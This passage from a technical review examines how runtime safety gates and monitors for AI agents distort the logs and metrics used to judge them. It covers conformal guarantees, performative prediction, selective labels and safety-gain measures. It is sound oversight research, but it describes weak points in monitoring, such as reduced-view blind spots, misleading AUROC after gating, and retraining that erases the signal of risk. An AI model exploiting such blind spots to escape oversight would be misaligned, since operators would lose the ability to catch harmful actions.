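Unlike an imitator, a gate doesn't choose every action. If nothing changes until the gate first acts, a run with a gate is the same up to that point as a run without one. A gate with a false positive rate of $\epsilon$ per step can therefore affect, and so cause to fail, at most a share $T\epsilon$ of good runs that are $T$ steps long. In the worst case, the number of failed runs grows linearly with $T$, but the number of wasted steps grows quadratically, since each affected run can lose up to $T$ steps.

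The conditions for linear growth still apply. An operator should measure the false positive rate with the gate switched on, and choose a response that the agent can recover from with little extra work, such as a restart that lets a coding agent reuse its old edits.

DAgger itself is harder to apply to a gate, because it needs an expert who can label each new situation. The expert would have to label whether intervening at that point helps, and finding that out takes repeated reruns.

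### A gate that selects its own input

*The Gate, Not the Cache* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) isolates one form of feedback in a controlled experiment. Its gate chooses which parts of the camera image a robot model processes in full. The gate is there to save computation, not for safety.

The model divides each image into a few hundred patches. At a skip ratio of 0.9, it computes only one patch in ten and either reuses old results for the others or deletes them. The gate chooses the next patches using the model's attention, which indicates how strongly the model drew on each patch. The attention comes either from the reduced computation that has just controlled the robot or from a separate pass over the full image, whose action the system discards. Luo and colleagues tested all combinations from the same 91 starting states of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Without skipping,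 the success rate was 1.00.

| Source of the gate's information | Success, old results reused | Success, patches deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Its own reduced view | 0.68 | 0.31 |

A skipped patch adds no new information to the next choice, so the gate may keep skipping it even after something important has moved there. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. With the full view, the gate kept selecting the patches around the arm and the bottle, and the robot finished within 14 rounds of actions. With the reduced view, its selection drifted to other patches, and the robot had not finished when it reached the limit of 35 rounds.

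Luo and colleagues also tested two warning signals, and neither gave reliable warning of the failure. One was how much the planned actions changed when they queried the model again partway through a round, and the other was how far the arm strayed from its commanded path. Early in the run, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.65. Over whole runs, the AUROC appeared to reach 0.80, but this was because failed runs continued to the 35-round limit, while the median successful run ended after 17 to 19 rounds. When adjusted for run length, the AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.44, worse than chance.

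SAFE-Pruner processes the full image again only when a consistency score drops. That score depends on the patches that the gate has kept. In a reimplementation, the method triggered on 3 of 3,222 images, and the success rate fell to 0.19. The published threshold was part of the problem, because even a score based on the full view would rarely have crossed it. Raising the threshold brought the success rate back to 1.00, but only when the trigger fired on 90% of images. The model then took about twice as long to respond as it would have without skipping.

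Luo and colleagues therefore run a full pass after every round, while the robot is moving and the processor would otherwise be idle. The benefit depends on the task. With deletion, the two sources of information gave similar results on these tasks up to a skip ratio of 0.6, and on another set of tasks they did not differ significantly even at 0.97.

A safety monitor could develop the same blind spot if its earlier scores determined what it reads later. For example, an operator might save money by checking a run less often after a series of low scores. If the agent then started to misbehave, the monitor would see less of it, and the low number of alarms would seem to justify checking less often. Full checks at fixed intervals, whatever the scores, would limit this risk.

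### Guarantees that end at the first alarm

Conformal methods offer a guaranteed false alarm rate without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use one to set a threshold for a language model's output. From $n$ safe calibration runs, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{runs with a false alarm} + 1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

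With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, at most four of the runs may contain an alarm.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. If you rank all 100 runs by their most suspicious moment, the new one is then equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five.

If the gate changes nothing before its first alarm, the guarantee holds up to that alarm. At most 5% of safe runs will have a false alarm, on average over possible calibration sets. The guarantee doesn't cover a second alarm, because by then the run contains a block, rollback or warning that no calibration run contains. In the example where the false positive rate rose from 1% to 10%, a conformal method could limit the share of runs with a false alarm but not the number of alarms in those runs.

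A gate that permanently stops the run can raise only one alarm. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for the first intervention. They use complete runs without interventions to label each run by whether it would have needed one. They also assume that the runs within each of these two groups are exchangeable, which rules out systematic shifts between past and future runs. In a test on a coding agent, their monitor stopped one of the 34 successful runs it had learned from (2.9%) and three of 22 new successful runs (13.6%). With so few runs, the true rate for new ones could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the increase may be due to chance.

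Some conformal methods allow for feedback, in which the data a model has learned from influence the inputs it encounters next. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers this for models that propose new molecules to test, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends it to many rounds. Both assume that the relation between an input and its outcome stays fixed, so the model's choice of molecule doesn't change how that molecule behaves.

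According to Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, there is a further problem when someone uses conformal results to choose a policy. The guarantees in that earlier work apply to a policy fixed in advance, and choosing one on the basis of the results invalidates them. Their own method starts with data from a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe. It estimates the average loss $\ell$ of a new policy $\pi$ by giving more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often:

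$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\ell(x,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right].$$

The method then caps this ratio. It starts with a strict cap and loosens it only as long as the estimated risk, with a safety margin, remains acceptable.

This is hard to apply to a gate for two reasons. First, the ratios multiply over a whole run. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Second, the method assumes that the environment responds as it did before, but a blocked command returns a refusal instead of its normal output. If the recordings contain no refusals, reweighting them can't show how the monitor scores the steps after a refusal.

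Another approach is to allow for some shift in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does this for a controller whose decisions lead it into new states. It divides the states into regions and derives error bounds that tolerate a difference between calibration and use within each region. For an agent's gate, the allowance would have to be at least as large as the real shift, which is unknown until the agent has run with the gate.

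### Offline and closed-loop scores in driving

Research on self-driving cars has measured how well offline scores predict closed-loop performance. An offline test starts from a recorded situation and scores the route a planner proposes for the next few seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several reasons why the results differ. One is that the offline test uses situations an expert driver got into, while the closed-loop test uses situations that result from the planner's own driving.

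Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores four-second plans against recorded traffic that doesn't react. Bench2Drive has 220 simulated routes with traffic that does. The table gives the rank correlation of each offline measure with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 means the same order:

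| Offline measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

The traditional offline measure, distance from the expert's path, had a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners. The negative sign is expected because a smaller distance is better, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

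The overall offline score predicted the closed-loop ranking well, but the collision avoidance score, the measure closest to what a safety monitor is for, predicted it poorly. This is partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves little difference to rank them by. SafeDrive had the best results on all three safety measures but ranked third overall offline and fifth in closed-loop driving.

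Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to overcautious driving, which the closed-loop test penalises. Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress in the offline test than two of the planners that beat it in closed loop. The closed-loop scores also come from a version of the benchmark that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the driving score.

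The study also suggests a "snowball effect". A slightly slow planner might lose about 2% in a four-second test, but on a full route it could miss a green light, wait through the red and fall further behind. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The eight planners also differ in their sensors and training data, and one planner's closed-loop score can vary by about five points from run to run.

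Comparing versions of the same system avoids some of these differences. *iPad* (2025) reports that across 20 saved versions of one driving model, better offline collision scores correlated with worse closed-loop driving. This may be because the recorded traffic didn't react to the car.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested 83 planners. Two older offline scores had almost no correlation with closed-loop results, while the best existing approach explained about 70% of the variation. They then generated camera views from positions that a planner's own driving might lead to, up to two metres to either side of where the expert was after four seconds, as well as further ahead and behind. They tested each planner from these positions and gave the most weight to those near the end of its own planned route.

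The new test raised the explained variation to about 80%. Scoring an eight-second plan from the recorded position gave no such improvement, so looking further ahead doesn't explain the gain by itself. Some of the gain may come from having more data, because the new test added 4,164 situations to the original 244. A comparable test for a software agent would need realistic guesses about what the agent does after a block, which are harder to make than guesses about where a car will be in four seconds.

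## How a gate changes the records by which it is judged

A gate affects more than the run it interrupts, because people use the logs to decide whether the gate works and often to train the next monitor. Those logs record what happened with the gate on, and a monitor can get a very different AUROC on them than on logs from an ungated agent.

### Three ways to log a stopped run

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would do harm if nothing stopped them. A monitor flags 80 of these and 90 of the 900 harmless runs. Because the monitor gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC is the average of the true positive rate (0.80) and the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag (0.90), which is 0.85.

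The gate stops all 170 flagged runs, which prevents the 80 harms they would have caused. The log now contains 20 harmful runs, none of them flagged, and 980 harmless runs, 170 of them flagged. No harmful run scores higher than a harmless one, and each ties with the 810 harmless runs that the monitor didn't flag. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 810/980, or about 0.41. The gate has prevented 80% of the harm, but in the log its monitor looks worse than chance and every flag looks like a false alarm.

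A different logging rule produces the opposite error. A stopped run hasn't finished its task, so a simple script would record it as a failure. The log then contains 190 bad runs, 170 of them flagged. This counts every alarm as correct, including the 90 false ones, and raises the AUROC to 0.95. Even a monitor that flagged 170 runs at random would score 0.84 under this rule, though it would stop only 17 of the harmful runs.

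The operator could also leave out the stopped runs, since nobody knows how they would have ended. The remaining 830 runs all have the same score, so every pair is tied.

| Stopped runs in the log | Bad runs in the log | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 100 | 0.85 |
| Recorded as harmless | 20 | 0.41 |
| Recorded as failures | 190 | 0.95 |
| Left out | 20 | 0.50 |

An operator who knows nothing about the 170 stopped runs can't rule out that all of them were harmless, or that all of them would have done harm, so the monitor's true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.95. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) reach a similar conclusion about hospital alerts. They argue that without data on the effects of interventions, an evaluation needs strong assumptions or can only give a best-case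 bound.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and the prediction self-fulfilling. An alarm is also self-fulfilling if it makes the gate stop a run that would have succeeded. An alarm that prevents the harm it predicts is self-defeating, which is what the operator wants.

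*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also describes predictions that change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. If a gate stops a run that was going to fail anyway, the run still fails, but now the gate is the cause. In the log, this run looks the same as one that would have succeeded if the gate had not stopped it.

Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the induced distribution of a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on the data it induces:

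$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $Z$ is a case together with its outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it induced itself:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

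Retraining a stable model on its own logs gives back the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas also describe a simple gate. Suppose runs of a certain kind do harm 80% of the time if nobody intervenes. The gate intervenes harder as the monitor's forecast $f$ rises, making the harm rate $0.8 - 0.5\,(f - 0.5)$. The loss is the squared error of the forecast.

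| Forecast | Harm rate with the gate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, correct without a gate | 65% | 0.250 |
| 0.70, stable | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.65, optimal | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The stable forecast of 0.70 matches the harm rate it produces. The optimal forecast is too low, but its squared error is smaller because it leads to weaker interventions, which make the harm more certain and so easier to predict. The forecast with the largest error prevents the most harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence events, but are often undesirable.

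An evaluator can avoid this by making $\ell$ measure how bad the outcome is instead of how wrong the forecast is. The optimal model is then the one whose gate works best. But finding it requires knowing $D(\theta)$ for every candidate, and a log contains data from only one of them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's own induced data is enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with all the others. The paper also notes that the basic framework has no memory, so it leaves out users and agents who gradually adapt to a gate.

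In the example, retraining moves the forecast from 0.80 to 0.65, then to 0.725, and it eventually settles at 0.70. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A gate with a hard threshold can break this condition, because a tiny change in the model may move a whole group of runs across the threshold.

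### When a lower AUROC is good news

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a medical model can harm patients and look better for it. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

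Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing group, where 60 patients survive with or without it, but in the fast-growing group 40 survive with it and only 20 without. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates are now further apart.

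The general result holds under several assumptions. Treatment and outcome are yes-or-no, and a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only the group with the higher prediction. The size of each group stays the same, and both outcomes are possible in each group.

Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUROC rises if the predicted gap between the groups widens, and falls if it narrows or reverses. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, however well the model did on the old data, the AUROC can't fall if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and must fall if treatment makes it less likely in both.

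Deployment does harm if it takes away a treatment that helped a group, or introduces one that makes a group worse off. Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the old policy and how the AUROC moved can tell harm from benefit:

| The model predicts | Treated before deployment | If the AUROC rises, deployment was | If the AUROC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Everyone | harmful | beneficial |
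| A good outcome, such as survival | No one | beneficial | harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | No one | harmful | beneficial |

A new gate on an agent that used to run freely belongs in the last row, so a lower AUROC is a good sign, as it was for the gate that averted 80 harms. Suppose instead that the 100 bad runs are failed tasks, and that the gate's warnings save 10 of the flagged runs from failing but cause 40 others to fail. Failures rise from 100 to 130, and the AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.89.

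The third row applies if every action used to need human approval and now only those the gate flags as suspicious do. If more of the unflagged actions do harm without that approval step, the AUROC falls.

These rules can fail when the monitor has more than two scores. Take 300 runs in three equal groups with failure rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, which the monitor ranks correctly. The gate acts on the upper two groups, lowering the middle group's failure rate to 10% but having no effect on the top group. This rescues 40 runs and harms none, but the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.88, so the gate would count as harmful under the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with more than two groups to future work. They also advise against using the table to evaluate new models, partly because outcomes can change over time for unrelated reasons.

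However, the harmful cases don't require extreme conditions. In simulations with treatments that help on average, some harmful deployments raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

### Calibrated before and after

Calibration after deployment is no better as evidence of success. Let $\mu(x)$ be the rate of the predicted outcome in group $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if the group gets the treatment and 0 if it doesn't. Then

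$$\mu_{\text{after}}(x) - \mu_{\text{before}}(x) = \bigl(\pi_{\text{after}}(x) - \pi_{\text{before}}(x)\bigr) \times \text{effect}(x),$$

where $\text{effect}(x)$ is how much the treatment changes the rate. If the same model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the left side is zero for both groups. In each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

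This goes too far, because a decision can matter in ways that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, they would have avoided the side effects with no change in their survival or the model's calibration. Similarly, a gate that stops only runs that are certain to fail saves tokens and leaves their failure rate at 100%. When failure is only likely, stopping changes outcomes. If the gate stops every run with a 95% risk of failure, they all fail, and the forecast is 5 points too low.

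The proof also requires each group to have its own score, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' setup with a yes-or-no feature. If runs with different prospects share a score, their outcomes can change in opposite directions. Suppose 100 runs have a predicted risk of 80%, and the gate prevents bad outcomes in ten of them and causes bad outcomes in ten others. The monitor is still calibrated, but 20 runs end differently. So calibration before and after deployment implies only that the average outcome at each score stayed the same.

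The theorem applies to a single model checked twice. A monitor retrained on gated runs can be well calibrated for those runs even if the gate prevents a lot of harm, as with the stable forecast of 0.70.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A gate often prevents anyone from learning an outcome at all, in addition to changing the outcomes that the log records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives examples from bail and lending. A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended on bail, and a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Researchers call these selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The same problem occurs with diagnostic tests in medicine, where statisticians call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains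 that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the definitive examination.

Blocked actions are an extreme case because they have no outcome to record. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, the agent responds to a block by proposing another action from the same state, so the log contains an outcome only for the second action. Runs that a monitor stops also have no outcome, and the Trajectory Proper Score of Raghu and colleagues doesn't cover them.

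Hidden outcomes can also keep an outdated rule in place. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that excludes patients with a predicted survival chance below 10% from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. If the treatment improves, some of these patients might benefit, but nobody would find out because none of them receive it. Similarly, a gate could keep blocking a type of command that a newer version of the agent would use safely.

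### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to let some flagged actions through at random. If the operator ignores a random tenth of the alarms and counts each of those runs ten times, the totals are correct on average. In the example with 170 alarms, 17 runs would continue and about eight would do harm, which gives the correct estimate of 80 harmful runs. But with so few cases, the estimate could by chance fall anywhere from about 40 to 120. To measure the share of correct alarms to within 10 percentage points, the operator would have to ignore about 96 alarms, and about 45 of those runs would do harm.

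An operator might let a random sample of flagged actions run when they are pointless web searches, but not when they would delete a customer's database. The sample then covers only low-stakes alarms, and the monitor's accuracy on searches is weak evidence of its accuracy on deletions.

The operator also has to decide whether to let through a single action or the rest of the run. If one action passes but the gate stays on, the log shows how the run ends with the gate acting on later steps. To measure what the agent would do alone, the operator has to switch the gate off for the rest of the run. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar approach for medicine, in which nobody calculates a risk score for a random group of patients. These patients lose any benefit of the score, so the paper calls for careful thought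 about the ethics.

Reweighting uses only the outcomes already in the log. It gives each known outcome a weight of $1/e$, where $e$ is the probability that a case like it would have a known outcome. A gate that blocks everything above a threshold makes $e$ zero for the blocked cases, so they have no known outcomes to reweight. Reweighting requires $e$ to be above zero for every type of case, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels.

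Some flagged actions may go ahead because a person overrules the gate, but these aren't a random sample. A reviewer might approve a deletion after checking that a backup exists. If the log has no record of the backup, the approved deletions look the same as the rejected ones but are safer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that adjusting for such unrecorded reasons is infeasible.

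Detecting that a monitor has got worse can be easier than measuring how good it is. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid checks are possible even when doctors intervene, if the checks compare predictions with outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Among these patients, treatment must also be unrelated to remaining risk, or the resulting bias must stay constant over time. That bias can change as doctors come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags.

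In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use a worst-case estimate for the missing outcomes. They assume that similar cases have similar risks, which limits how risky a rejected case can be when it resembles accepted ones. They then train the model against the worst possibility within those limits. In a simulation of bank lending with 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closer than any competing method to a model that had every outcome. A reweighting method diverged, possibly because of the hard threshold.

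But accepted cases alone aren't enough to estimate how quickly risk changes between similar cases. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed they knew this rate in their main experiments, and in another they estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random. The assumption that similar cases carry similar risk is also weaker for agents than for borrowers, because a command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a few characters from one that deletes everything.

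An operator can find out what a blocked action would have done, without real harm, by replaying it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The operator restores the state from before the alarm, executes the action and lets the agent continue. Because the agent doesn't always make the same choices, the operator has to repeat the replay several times from each point. Sandboxes work well for files and code, which are easy to copy. They are much less useful for an email whose harm depends on how the recipient reacts.

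Comparing guarded runs with unguarded ones gives similar information. When reviewers did this for *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of guardrails for a coding agent, they found 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the unguarded run. In 100 of these, the agent still completed all the harmless work. They also found 32 cases with only adverse effects, including seven where the agent did something abnormal that it hadn't done in the unguarded run. As with recoveries and disruptions, some of these differences may be due to chance.

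When neither a random sample nor a replay is possible, experts can judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients with brain injuries when earlier treatment decisions make it impossible to observe their chance of recovery. It evaluates these patients separately from those with a known outcome and treats the experts' answers as imperfect. A security engineer can probably tell whether a blocked command would have exposed a password, but judging whether a stopped run would have solved its task is much harder.

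Even if evaluators knew what every blocked action would have done, they could recover only the monitor's ROC curve for the ungated agent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that when a gate makes fallible judgements about irreversible actions, such a curve doesn't necessarily determine how the gated agent performs.

### What a monitor learns from a gated log

Stopped runs make the next monitor's training data wrong or incomplete, depending on how they are logged. If the log records them all as failures, the new monitor learns to imitate the old one, including its 90 false alarms. Leaving them out gives the new monitor no examples of the 80 harmful runs that the old one caught.

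Recording stopped runs as harmless is the most dangerous option, because it can remove the evidence that they were risky. In the log, the harm rate is zero among the 170 flagged runs and 2.4% among the rest. A new monitor trained on this log would rate the kind of runs that used to be flagged as the safest. If the gate stops runs only when their predicted risk is at least 10%, it now stops none, and all 100 harms occur. In the next log, the harm rate among these runs is 47%, so the third monitor flags them again. Harms alternate between 20 and 100 per 1,000 runs, although neither the agent nor its tasks have changed.

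Liley and colleagues compare this to seeing a low rate of flu in a vaccinated population and concluding that people no longer need the vaccine. They prove that with repeated retraining, the score can either settle at a value that predicts its own effect or alternate permanently between two values. They also show that a better training method can make the results worse.

Retraining doesn't always erase the signal, though. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's prediction. If training also penalises large predictions strongly enough, retraining converges to a rescaled copy of the independent part. When interventions make harm less likely, this copy still ranks the runs in the right order, so retraining preserves the monitor's AUROC for ungated outcomes. But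 proportionality fails for a gate with a hard threshold, which has its full effect just above the threshold and none just below it. The proof also needs outcomes for every type of run, and blocking removes some of those outcomes.

Retraining can go wrong even if every label is correct, because a successful gate leaves few failures to learn from. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines the same problem in models that improve through training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, success required a correct answer in the right format, and one monitor scored only the format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and the monitor's AUROC for predicting success fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The monitor still separated successes from badly formatted answers with an AUROC of 0.995, but those answers now made up only about 4%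 of failures.

A gate shifts the mix of failures in the same way when it blocks the kind its monitor recognises. The operator sees a low AUROC, assumes the monitor has deteriorated and retrains it on recent data, which contain almost no examples of what it is supposed to catch. In a test on comments labelled by emotion, a monitor for annoyance had an AUROC of 0.679. Retraining it with correct labels but only eight annoyed comments lowered the AUROC to 0.545, and adding 80 random examples barely raised it.

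Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a monitor on the failures it is meant to detect and keeping those failures in the training data. In their study of heart recordings, this prevented the damage from retraining. A gate's operator would keep the recordings from before deployment and add blocked actions whose outcomes came from a random sample or a sandbox. However, old recordings become less representative as the agent changes. Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from outcomes alone whether a model's errors come from such changes or from its own interventions.

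*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. Doing this for an agent requires a log that records every alarm, what the gate did in response and which version of the monitor raised it.

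## Measuring the gated system

A gate distorts its own log, so to find out whether it works, an operator must compare the same agent with and without the gate. The comparison requires a measure that applies to both versions and a test large enough to detect the difference.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures. They had cars and drones in mind, which use machine learning to interpret camera images, but the definitions also fit agents. Each run gets two totals: a safety return $S$, which adds up how safe the later states are, and a mission return $M$, which adds up progress on the task. The measures are averages over all the situations the system might meet:

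$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\,[S_{\text{gated}} - S_{\text{alone}}]$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\,[S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{gated}}]$$
$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\,[M_{\text{alone}} - M_{\text{gated}}]$$

"Alone" means the system without a gate, and "ideal" means a system that makes no mistakes. When you add safety gain and residual hazard, $S_{\text{gated}}$ cancels:

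$$\text{safety gain} + \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\,[S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{alone}}].$$

The sum is the hazard of the ungated system, which is the same whatever gate the operator adds.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 runs would do harm, and a gate stops 80 of those and 90 harmless ones. If a harmful run has a safety return of −1 and any other run 0, the safety gain is 0.08 and the residual hazard is 0.02, which add up to the original hazard of 0.10. If the 90 harmless runs would have completed their tasks and the harmful ones would not, the availability cost is 0.09.

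Safety gain can be negative. In one of Guerin and colleagues' examples, a drone has to make an emergency landing. If a false alarm rules out a good landing site, the remaining options may be more dangerous. Availability cost can be negative too. If $M$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, availability cost equals the drop in the success rate, so it is negative when the gate saves more runs than it causes to fail.

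### How the offline assumptions return

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, because that would require knowing every situation and everything that would follow from it. Guerin and colleagues therefore approximate them by replacing the true returns with estimates and averaging over a labelled dataset instead of all possible situations.

The simplest estimate gives each case a safety return of 0 if the monitor misses an error and 1 otherwise, and a mission return of 0 if it raises a false alarm and 1 otherwise. With a base rate $p$ of errors, the measures become

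$$\text{safety gain} = p\,\text{TPR}, \quad \text{residual hazard} = p\,(1-\text{TPR}), \quad \text{availability cost} = (1-p)\,\text{FPR}.$$

The safety gain and availability loss are estimated from the monitor's offline error rates, scaled by how common the agent's errors are. The net benefit is the safety gain minus the availability loss, converted at the operator's exchange rate between the two. The estimate assumes that catching an error prevents all its harm, that every false alarm reduces availability by the same amount, and that an alarm changes nothing later in the run.

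Guerin and colleagues show how much this matters with a simulated car. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its image recognition model detects someone in its path. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly suddenly. The researchers ran 53 simulations with different faults in the camera image, such as smoke, sun flare or missing patches, and scored the monitor in two ways:

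| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each image separately | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Comparing drives with and without the monitor | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored on individual images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rarely raised a false alarm. In full drives, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80%. The car stayed stopped after any alarm, so a false alarm that counted as only one error in the image score ended the whole drive.

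The 80% is not an estimate for ordinary driving, where camera faults are much rarer. "Half" is also a rough number, because the figures imply only eight accidents, four of which the monitor prevented. But both rows describe the same monitor in the same simulated situation, so their results differ because of the scoring method.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use the same three measures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, but calculate them from single images. Their model locates the runway in pictures taken during a landing approach. It made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways. They tested three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, another checks whether the image looks unusual (too bright, for example), and the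 third checks whether the model's internal features differ from those of correct detections.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the images with errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

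The combination looks even weaker compared with random rejection. The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images, for a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a gain of 0.082. The internal-features monitor did better on its own, since it was 2.4 times as likely to reject an image with an error as one without.

The test involved no real or simulated flights. An approach produces a long series of images of the same runway, and the availability cost would be 0.311 whether the rejected images were scattered through the series or came in a row. The aircraft can probably rely on the images in between if the rejections are scattered, but the pilot may have to abandon the landing if they are consecutive.

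### Four ways to test a gate

An operator can test a gate in four ways, each closer to real use than the one before.

The easiest method is to replay recorded runs through the monitor and note when it would have raised an alarm. This measures how early the alarms come and how many good runs they would interrupt. It can also estimate the effect of stopping a run, because the operator knows what happens after a stop. With several recordings of each task, replay can also simulate restarts, as in the earlier simulation with token budgets. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a warning or a block.

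Running the same tasks with and without the gate shows how the gate changes outcomes. Recovery and disruption rates come from such paired runs, and Guerin and colleagues' simulated drives are another example. A third set of runs, with random alarms, shows whether the timing of the monitor's alarms matters. But paired runs need tasks that the operator can reset, which in practice means benchmarks and sandboxes. They also leave out users, who may start to ignore alarms or find ways around the gate.

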